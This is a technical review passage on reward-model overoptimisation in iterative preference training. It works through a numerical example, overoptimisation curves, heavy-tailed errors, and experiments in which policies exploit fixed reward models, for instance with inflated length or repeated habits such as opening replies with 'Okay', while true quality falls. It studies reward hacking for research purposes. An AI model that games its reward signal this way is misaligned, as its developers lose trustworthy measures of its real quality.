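| Rounds | Mean length | Mean score | Mean true value | Correlation | Mean length, refitted | Mean true value, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.25 |
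| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −0.28 | 1.75 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.00 | 0.75 | −0.57 | 1.88 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 1.94 | 2.00 |

With the fixed reward model, the answers after five rounds are no better overall than at the start, because their excess length cancels out the gain in quality. The score still rises by 1.25 every round, so a developer watching it would see no sign of trouble. The correlation changes sign between rounds two and three, where the true value peaks.

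If the reference stays at the starting policy, training stops at the first round's result, with a true value of 0.75. This is safe but gives up the 1.25 available from one more round. The compromise update approaches the same result. With half-sized steps, and a score instead of the win rates Nan and colleagues use, it takes mean length to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and on towards 1.

For the refitted version, suppose accurate raters label the current policy's answers each round, and the reward model stays linear with a weight of 1 on quality. The best-fitting weight on length is then 1 − 0.5 × (mean length). This weight starts at 1 and drops to 0.5 after the first round and 0.25 after the second. Each round, mean length rises by the current weight, so it approaches the best length, 2, and the true value keeps rising. The refitted reward model is still inaccurate for answers far from the current ones,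 but it only has to give the correct direction of improvement from the current answers. In round two, the refitted model does slightly worse than the fixed one because its smaller step leaves the answers too short.

### What the example leaves out

The example is more favourable than real training in several ways. Quality improves by 0.25 every round, which is why the last column never levels off, and the raters never make a mistake. The policy also keeps its full variety of answers, whereas Wolf and colleagues warn that a policy carried over from round to round may lose so much variety that later rounds achieve nothing. Restarting each round from the original model, which they also tested, is one way to avoid this. The length problem is fairly realistic, though. In the *AIPO* experiment, answers grew by about a third when Mistral trained on its own outputs.

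The example also assumes that each round finds the exact optimum, as if training covered every possible answer. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which a method that samples only from its current policies needs on the order of e^{1/(4β)} samples to make real progress. That is about 12 samples at β = 0.1 but 72 billion at β = 0.01. Sampling only from current policies also gives some protection, because training cannot reinforce an overrated answer that the policy never produces.

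Two training runs with the same target can end at different policies. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive the β/T equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then show that it fails in practice. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on feedback from an 8-billion-parameter simulated rater. One run used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. The other kept the original reference and used β = 0.06, a fifth as large. After 1,200 steps the proxy scores were roughly the same, in line with the theory, but the simulated rater scored the run with resets much higher.

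Resets still helped when β was tuned for each method, so their advantage was not simply the result of a badly chosen comparison run. They raised this model's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. They also raised the win rate for two of the three other models tested, but made almost no difference for the third, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with them). Keeping the original reference and lowering β each round (β/2 in the second, β/3 in the third and so on) beat a constant β but did not match resets.

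Ackermann and colleagues think the long training between resets explains this. After the score levels off, the policy keeps settling into a flat region, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the score. They found that the reward model was also more accurate on the policy's answers there, so the next round had a better starting point. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and they acknowledge that a reward model could also be wrong in a flat region.

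Resets look worse in *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026). Fu and Xue ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, moving the reference each time. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater and flipped 10% of its labels at random. The win rate peaked in round two and fell in round three. They attribute the drop to errors that the policy learns in one round and carries into the next round's reference. That fits the derivation, but random flips are a different problem from a reward model that makes the same mistake every time. The method also differs, and Ackermann and colleagues found that resets did little for DPO even with clean labels.

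### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues published the first careful measurements of how true value rises and falls under optimisation, in 2022. They plotted the simulated rater's score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the gain R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The first formula is for choosing the best of n answers, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants a and b have different values in each formula and are written as α and β in the paper. Roughly, a sets how fast the early gains come, and b sets how fast they erode. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to distribution shift. They found that b shrank smoothly as the reward model got larger. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully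 at n = 60,000.

The worked example follows the best-of-n curve exactly, even though it trains a policy. Its KL divergence after T rounds is 0.625T², so the square root of the divergence, d, is 0.79T, and the gain in true value is d(1.58 − 0.40d). A single feature that helps at first and then hurts can therefore produce the measured curve. Many other features could produce the same curve, so the match doesn't show that length was the problem in the experiments.

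KL divergence was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n to achieve the same change in score. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning runs made the true score level off sooner, but did not improve the score reached at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early, but warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

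They also used the reinforcement learning curve to predict what retraining would do. Suppose a developer trains a fresh reward model in each of k rounds, and each round covers a distance d/k. If a and b stay the same and distances add up, the final gain is

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

More rounds reduce the loss from distribution shift, but not the loss from selection, which is part of *a*. Even after retraining on new answers, the next winning answer may have won because the reward model's error happened to favor it.

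In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality in DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. With a weak KL penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and then declined. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the fit is weak evidence for the logarithm. Gao and colleagues had already noted that the formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

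The original study also had no formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Whatever the training method, the gain is at most

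$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of them suit the prompt, no policy can do better than pick the best of about 2pM answers. The maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 ln n), so the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter simulated rater, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √(ln M) closely, with an R² of about 0.95 to 0.99, though for the smallest reward model ln M without the square root fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Their formula is an upper limit that levels off, so it describes how high the peak can be but not the decline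 beyond it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

All of this assumes that very large errors are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero.

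If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a lot with almost no KL penalty by changing very few answers. Suppose that, for any t greater than 1, one reference answer in t³ has an error above t. A policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise writes answers with errors above 1,000 raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of about 0.15 nats. If it instead writes answers with errors above a million, with a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats. In both versions, nearly all of the policy's answers are unchanged, and so is their true value.

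These policies are possible in theory, but training may not find them. In this example, an answer with an error above 1,000 appears once in a billion samples, and a round of Dong and colleagues' recipe draws only 160,000. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, the best result was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models may behave differently.

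Heavy-tailed errors also make selection worse. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies errors whose chance of exceeding t falls like e^{−t^θ}, where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The largest of n such errors grows like (ln n)^{1/θ}. Going from 8 answers to 1,000 raises the expected maximum error from 1.4 to 3.2 standard deviations above the mean when errors are normal, and from 1.5 to 12.5 when θ = 1/2.

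Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability. Its order-2 form is the logarithm of the average squared ratio in the bound by Hsu and colleagues. The two policies above have order-2 divergences of 11.5 and 18.4 nats, so the more extreme one now receives the larger penalty. A simpler remedy is to bound the reward, but Kwa and colleagues caution that this distorts training where extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading.

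### Errors that do not compound

Light tails alone do not keep a policy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and nothing caps the true value, then true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. As in the selection example, the score is always too high, but the answers keep improving. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues had seen true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value are not independent.

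In the worked example, the reward model's error is not independent of the score, because the length that raises an answer's score also determines how far the reward model overrates it. Heavy tails play no part, since the score is normally distributed. If the reward model had instead overrated a harmless habit unrelated to quality or length, the policy would have picked up the habit and the true value would have kept rising.

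Kwa and colleagues show that it is not enough for the reward model to be right on average at every level of true value, a weaker condition than full independence. In their counterexample, true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers perfectly when their true value is above 1 or below −1, but makes large, unbiased errors on those in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from in-between answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. However high the developer sets the minimum score, the average true value of the answers that meet it ends up no higher than 1.

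## What do experiments with a fixed reward model show?

In experiments with a fixed reward model, answers usually improve at first. The improvement often continues over two or three rounds of DPO, while the answers grow longer. In some longer reinforcement learning runs, independent measures of quality later fell while the reward model's score kept rising. One careful experiment in mathematics is a counterexample, because the reward stayed about as accurate at the end of training as at the start.

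### Measuring drift

The most direct test of drift is to show people answers from successive versions of the policy and ask which they prefer. These raters should be *held out*, meaning that their judgements are not used in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on language models in a live product, compared each version with the one before it. The newer version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time in human evaluations, whereas the reward model predicted between 53.6% and 57.6%. The reward model correctly predicted that the newer version would win but overestimated the margin, as one would expect after selecting for its score. Distinguishing a 52.5% win rate from a tie at two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons, while distinguishing a 50.2% win rate takes about 250,000.

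Most researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. These judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval reports a *length-controlled win rate*. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the prompt and the difference in length, then estimates how often the model would win if lengths were equal. This corrects only for length. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which one specially written reply, repeated for every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

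When a task has an answer key, researchers can measure the gap between proxy and truth by subtracting the share of correct answers from the average reward. Without a key, the size of the gap is meaningless because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Researchers instead check whether the proxy score keeps rising after an outside benchmark has started to fall.

### More rounds, longer answers

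*AIPO*, a 2024 paper by Shen and colleagues, tested how the number of training rounds affects results when the total number of pairs stays constant. A Mistral model wrote new prompts as well as answers, and the same PairRM reward model ranked the answers in every round. Using more rounds with fewer pairs in each made training more stable and raised scores on benchmarks judged by GPT-4-Turbo. It also made the answers much longer, which Shen and colleagues warn can eventually lower performance and prevent further rounds from helping.

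Shen and colleagues suspect that the trouble with length comes partly from the answer pairs. A policy's own answers to a prompt have an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for answers in a public dataset written by several models. The average log-probabilities that the policy assigns to winning and losing answers also differ by only 2.6 nats for its own pairs, compared with about 100 for the public pairs. PairRM has trouble ranking such similar answers, but DPO still trains the policy to widen the gap between their probabilities. Shen and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but they found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length, so PairRM cannot be the whole explanation.

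In 2024, Tsai and colleagues ran experiments with Direct Nash Optimization, a form of repeated DPO, and they give figures for each round. In each of three rounds, the policy generated five answers to a prompt, and a labeller scored them together with a reference answer from a stronger model. The policy was then trained on pairs with a large enough difference in score, using the previous round's policy as the reference policy. The labeller was a prompted language model with frozen parameters, so it was fixed, but it was not a reward model trained on comparisons.

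Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o (%), then the average answer length in characters. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B, labelled by GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, labelled by Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B, labelled by GPT-4o | Mistral 7B, labelled by Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 31.7 / 2,237 | 31.7 / 2,237 | 6.8 / 1,375 | 6.8 / 1,375 |
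| 1 | 39.0 / 3,281 | 37.4 / 2,763 | 9.9 / 2,424 | 16.4 / 8,264 |
| 2 | 41.6 / 3,626 | 40.0 / 3,025 | 13.6 / 5,365 | 14.3 / 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3 / 3,786 | 40.1 / 3,185 | 18.4 / 7,506 | 16.3 / 7,699 |

When GPT-4o supplied the labels, the win rate rose in every round, but GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent. With Mistral Large as the labeller, the gain between rounds one and three shrank from 6.3 points to 2.8 for Llama and from 8.5 points to nothing for Mistral. This could mean that the later rounds mostly trained the policy to match GPT-4o's preferences, or that GPT-4o was simply the better labeller. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration once and noticed that Mistral Large formatted its ratings less consistently, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

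The growth in Mistral's answers is harder to dismiss, because after three rounds of GPT-4o's labels the average answer was more than five times as long as at the start. GPT-4o's own AlpacaEval answers average about 1,900 characters in the comparison by Shen and colleagues. Yet correcting for length barely changed Mistral's final win rate, from 18.5% to 18.4%. The judge may have given no credit for the extra text, or so many answers may have been far longer than the opponent's that the regression had too few comparisons of similar length to estimate the effect of length well. A person reading the answers might have settled the question quickly.

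Three rounds may also be too few for a decline to appear. *POET* (2025) ran DPO for more rounds on models that rewrite prompts for image generators, with GPT-4o as judge. All its measures improved for six rounds. After that, image quality and aesthetics declined, although the images kept matching the text more closely. Each round used about 10,000 of 60,000 training samples, so the decline began just as the data started to repeat. *POET* suggests that overfitting caused the decline, and the timing makes it hard to attribute to accumulated labelling errors.

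### A long run against human preferences

The clearest evidence of decline comes from reinforcement learning against reward models trained on people's choices. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two tasks with no answer key. One was replying to counselling clients, with a reward model trained on preferences derived from psychologists' annotations. The other was writing short stories, with a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Each run lasted 200 steps of 512 answers, or about 102,000 in total.

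In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark peaked and then fell. On MindEval, which rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, the score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end of training. On a creative writing benchmark scored out of 100, it fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models judged the outputs on both benchmarks. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two more judges rate the same conversations, and both found a similar fall. The counselling reward model had picked the preferred reply in 78% of its test pairs, but this accuracy did not indicate that the benchmark score would fall.

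The policy learned some odd habits that scored well. By the end of training, about 60% of its counselling replies started with "Okay", up from almost none, and nearly all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Odd habits also appeared in the private reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, which the reward model did not score. The share of these traces that named the online forum supplying the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

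Baldo and colleagues also used a language model to find bad habits in high-scoring training answers. It listed 20 in counselling, including several questions in one reply, long restatements of what the client had said, and unrequested lectures on why an exercise works. The 15 in fiction included circular, pseudo-profound dialogue, characters with ever more cosmic powers, and sentimental epilogues. Over 90% of the final counselling replies showed at least one listed habit, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start. The lists depend on what the language model classed as a flaw, and some entries are debatable.

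Most of these habits, such as a counsellor saying "Okay", would do little harm in a single reply. But a reward model scores one answer at a time, so the policy gets the same reward for the thousandth "Okay" as for the first. The effect also appears in the MindEval results, where about half of the overall fall comes from one of the five scales, which covers natural, unformulaic language.

MindEval scores still rose and then fell when the reward model could see some of the repetition. Baldo and colleagues tested this with a version in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated client and the reward model read the conversation so far. A single conversation would not show that thousands of others open the same way.

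### A frozen reward and a refitted one

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained a policy against a frozen reward, then repeated the run with a reward they kept updating. The reward came from 4,000 demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult and child users, rather than from preference pairs. A small classifier learned to tell the demonstrations from the policy's answers using eight features: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five topic proportions and length. The more an answer resembled a demonstration on these features, the higher its reward.

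The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to imitate the demonstrations. Over 1,250 steps with the frozen classifier, its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. In the second run, Wiliński and colleagues kept refitting the classifier on the policy's recent answers and matching demonstrations, and the average answer grew only from 553 to 648 tokens.

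The classifier is simple enough that its weights show what went wrong. For adult users, it gave a weight of 2.57 to length, measured in units of 2,048 tokens, and 2.75 to the square of length. By themselves, these two terms multiply the classifier's odds that an answer is a "demonstration" by about ten when the answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, though interactions with other features change the exact figure. By the end of the frozen run, a real demonstration outscored one of the policy's answers only about 8% of the time.

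Training on the frozen reward also lowered quality. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, the policy trained on the frozen reward beat the original Qwen model in 58.1% of decided comparisons, compared with 85.8% for the policy trained on the refitted reward. Imitation alone had reached 79.0%, so training on the frozen reward undid most of that gain.

The damage depended on including length as a feature. Without it, the frozen and refitted rewards gave 83.7% and 84.6%. Answers also did not grow uncontrollably long when training started from the original Qwen model, even with length included, probably because the classifier then had a real difference to learn. It correctly ranked the original model's answers against demonstrations 83% of the time. After imitation training this fell to 52%, barely better than chance, so the frozen weights probably reflected small, accidental differences.

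The experiment is good evidence that a frozen score can go wrong and that updating it can help. It is weaker evidence about retraining a preference model, because the refitting needed no new judgements and simply counted every demonstration as good and every policy answer as a contrast. Each version also ran only once.

### A reward that stayed accurate

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report that a frozen reward kept tracking whether answers were correct during training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. A judge with about 26 billion parameters estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. They *calibrated* these probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, so that, for example, about 80% of answers rated 0.8 should be correct, and then froze the judge.

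Training ran for 100 steps of 256 answers each, or 25,600 in all. Each answer was also checked against an answer key, but the result did not affect the reward. Throughout the run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key itself. Training on random rewards gave 72.8%. The policy's answers grew from 837 tokens to 1,056, but they also grew to 1,049 with the answer key as the reward, so longer answers are not always a sign of gaming.

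The paper's own comparisons count against calibration, the explanation in its title, as the reason the gap stayed flat. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained against a second judge, built on the same underlying model, whose verdicts came from ordinary next-word probabilities. Its average calibration error was about twice as large, 0.141 against 0.074, even after the same correction. Its average reward was also further from the truth, at 0.09 to 0.13 too low, but the gap showed no runaway growth there either. In another run, on problems that the policy usually failed, the main judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Still, the share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9–10% over 50 steps. Calibration affected the size of the error in these runs, but there is little sign that it stopped the error from growing.

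The short run may be part of the explanation. Baldo and colleagues trained on four times as many answers, with a much larger policy that was better able to find weaknesses. The average gap can also stay nearly flat because most answers are correct. Suppose 70% are correct, with an average reward of 0.90 on those and 0.07 on the rest. The gap, average reward minus the fraction correct, is then −0.05. If the policy learned to double its reward for wrong answers, the gap would move only to −0.03. Agnihotri and Kapoor also checked rankings, and correct answers outscored wrong ones about 96% of the time.

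The most important difference seems to be that the tasks are checkable. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong, and a large judge can often work out which. To earn much undeserved reward, a small policy has to write wrong solutions that a model about 15 times its size rates as correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor say that they cannot rule out this advantage of a strong judge over a weak policy, and they did not train against an ordinary preference reward model for comparison. Their tests outside mathematics suggest that a policy might earn undeserved reward more easily with computer programs, because programs that the judge gave more than a 90% chance of being correct were correct only 74% of the time.

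### What a simulated rater leaves out

Labels from a simulated rater are usually perfectly consistent, since the model gives the same answer a similar score every time. People are less consistent. Fu and Xue, whose DPO-trained model got worse in round three with 10% of the labels flipped, also tested other flip rates, including zero. People supplied the original labels for the first round, and the reward model supplied those for later rounds. The win rates below are percentages against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

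| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

With clean labels, three rounds look like steady progress, so an experiment with a noiseless simulated rater would have missed the decline entirely.

Random flips are still a mild kind of error. If a share ε of labels is flipped, an answer that raters prefer with probability p appears to win with probability

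$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 10% of labels flipped, an answer preferred 90% of the time appears to be preferred 82% of the time. It is still the preferred answer, so enough labels would recover the right order. At 50% flipped, the labels contain no information about the order, and above 50% the order reverses, which matches the bottom two rows of the table.

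Disagreement between people is different, because there may be no single correct ranking to recover. A simulated rater produces one score where a group of people might disagree. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly on the quality of language-model answers, even with a shared, calibrated rubric. When raters disagree like this, an experiment that treats one model's score as the truth cannot show which raters' judgments the policy has learned to match.

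People can also be persuaded by a wrong answer. Suppose they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 60% of the time. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of that 60%, and a policy trained on the labels will learn to be confident and wrong. A simulated rater might make the same mistake, but it would count as an improvement in the experiment. Using people as the final judges would not expose the problem either if they were persuaded in the same way. Exposing it takes a separate check, such as the answer key that Agnihotri and Kapoor kept out of training, or experts with time to verify the claims.

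### Long runs and many rounds

The declines that Baldo and colleagues and Wiliński and colleagues found came from single long runs, in which the policy wrote new answers at every step. These runs show that ordinary training can lead a policy to a fixed reward's errors, but they do not show how many rounds of DPO that would take. Shen, Tsai, Fu and their colleagues trained in separate rounds and moved the reference policy after each one, which lets the penalised target move further from the starting policy every time. The two kinds of experiment cannot be compared by counting steps or rounds, or by measuring KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues found to be a poor way to compare methods.

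None of those three multi-round experiments used people as the final judges. Dong and colleagues had people check some answers before choosing which model to publish, but those checks do not show how quality changed over the rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* reports human evaluations for many versions, but its reward models drew on internal and user traffic, so it is not a clean test of a closed loop.

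The missing experiment would keep one reward model fixed for perhaps ten rounds and ask new raters to compare each round's answers with the starting model's. About 400 comparisons a round would be enough to tell a 55% win rate from a tie. At a minute each, ten rounds would take about 67 hours of rating. Paying for that time would cost little compared with the training, although detecting smaller changes or checking for mistakes that raters find persuasive would take longer.

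## Does retraining the reward model on fresh labels stop the drift?

Developers began retraining reward models on new human comparisons several years before Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a system that trained its reward model before reinforcement learning began and retrained it 19 more times during the run. People labelled answers from the current policy throughout. Three quarters of the new labels were due by the halfway point, and training paused if labelling fell behind schedule. Fresh labels mattered for summarisation but not for simpler tasks that only involved style.

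Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe retraining reward models on fresh labels roughly weekly at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers had them chat with the newest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies rather than continuing to train the previous week's. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they also deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

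Bai and colleagues did all this because their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model began to score the policy higher than the other one did. The gap probably understates the problem, because it would not reveal mistakes that both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers. They blamed the unreliability on a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring answers, and the newest policies could supply more such answers to compare.

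Bai and colleagues also tested whether the new comparisons were better, not just more numerous. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of early answers, and another with the same number split equally among early answers, answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from the weekly policies. The settings were otherwise identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence from human judgments that labels on better answers are more useful. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because only a third of the mixture came from the weekly policies, and Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers also improved as the project went on.

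Retraining did not make the reward models' scores fully trustworthy, because the improvement that crowdworkers saw in the weekly policies still did not match what the models predicted. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons between early answers but only 67% of those involving the weekly policies, so predicting crowdworkers' preferences became harder as the answers got better.

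### Mistakes that fresh labels repeat

New labels correct a reward model only where the raters are right. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links, and the company's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. Another week of comparisons from the same people would have trained the reward model to reproduce their preference for such answers slightly more accurately.

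The question raters answer also matters. To collect data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two replies. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped. The researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask raters for the best reply in future.

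*Llama 2* (2023) says that Meta also collected human comparisons over a series of models. Annotators wrote simple prompts for the first model and harder ones for later models, so the prompts changed along with the answers. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the training mixture throughout. Dong and colleagues point out that neither company released all its data and training details, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much the fresh labels contributed.

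*CharacterFlywheel*, a more recent paper from a product team, found that the team's reward models went out of date quickly. On later batches of data, they predicted 55–60% of choices in ordinary chat comparisons and 50–55% of those made during live conversations; guessing would give 50% in both cases. Adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch without lowering it on older ones. The low scores could mean that the conversations had changed, or that choices made during a live conversation are hard to predict in any case.

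### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining under more controlled conditions, without human raters. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model already trained to imitate example answers, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the 7-billion-parameter simulated rater labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, a new reward model trained on the labels, and the policy trained against the result for 6,000 PPO steps. The researchers ran nearly every version with eight random seeds and tested the policies on 2,000 unseen prompts.

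In the first round, the simulated rater's score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and the score ended up below zero. The size of the fall matters more than the sign because these scores have no natural zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model could move just as far and keep positive scores.

This experiment added new labels from outside the loop every round, so it imitates an anchored loop. It did not test retraining a reward model on its own labels.

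The KL penalty was also very weak, at 0.0001 per nat, so moving 200 nats reduced a policy's reward by only 0.02 points. At 0.1 per nat, the reduction would have been 20 points. The experiment therefore tests retraining with almost no help from the penalty, and a developer who used a stronger penalty might never get near the point where the first round collapsed.

Wolf and colleagues also compared different ways of carrying data and models from one round to the next.

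| Carried into the next round | Options tested | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest 1,000; a sample of 1,000 from all rounds; all of them | Keeping all of them gave the highest true scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | The latest; the mean score of all; the lowest score from any; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; mean and lowest scores did much better with larger ones |
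| Policy | The latest; a blend of the latest and its starting point; the original model | Restarting from the original model was the most reliable |

Keeping all the comparisons gave the fourth reward model 4,000, four times as many as the other options, so much of the advantage may come from having more data. The version that kept only the latest 1,000 is a better test of whether fresh labels help. It used no more labels in round four than in round one, yet it avoided the collapse, presumably because the labels now covered the kind of answers that optimisation produces. However, this version was run with only four seeds, while the others had eight.

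Restarting the policy discards the previous round's training, but the earlier policies still contribute because they wrote the answers that the new reward model learned from. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three or four. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety described earlier. Blending the latest policy's parameters with those of its starting point gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

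Continuing from the previous round can work, as it did for Dong and colleagues, whose model improved over three rounds of DPO. The danger seems to be continuing from a policy that has already overoptimised, so a developer who wants to keep earlier progress needs to detect overoptimisation early. Wolf and colleagues think blending might eventually outperform restarting, particularly with larger reward models, but four rounds were too few to find out.

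The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained in the fourth with every option tested. Average scores hid some of this overoptimisation. The full distributions of scores from the reward model and the simulated rater moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round.

These models are very small by current standards, and the simulated rater applies one unchanging scale. The results are good evidence for collecting labels on the policy's latest answers and keeping the old labels, but weaker evidence about how many rounds a large model would need.

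### How the policy's answers affect retraining

Retraining might keep changing the reward model indefinitely. A reward model is *stable* if training a policy against it, labelling that policy's answers and retraining would give the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards a stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth. It must also be *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, like a bowl, and so has a single lowest point. Finally, a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can break this last condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer the best one.

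Even a stable reward model can leave the policy with poor answers, and Gauthier and colleagues explain how. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on the policy's answers. Retraining finds the parameters φ*(θ) that minimise L, so they depend on the policy. By the chain rule, the full effect of changing the policy is

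$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big) \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} \;+\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

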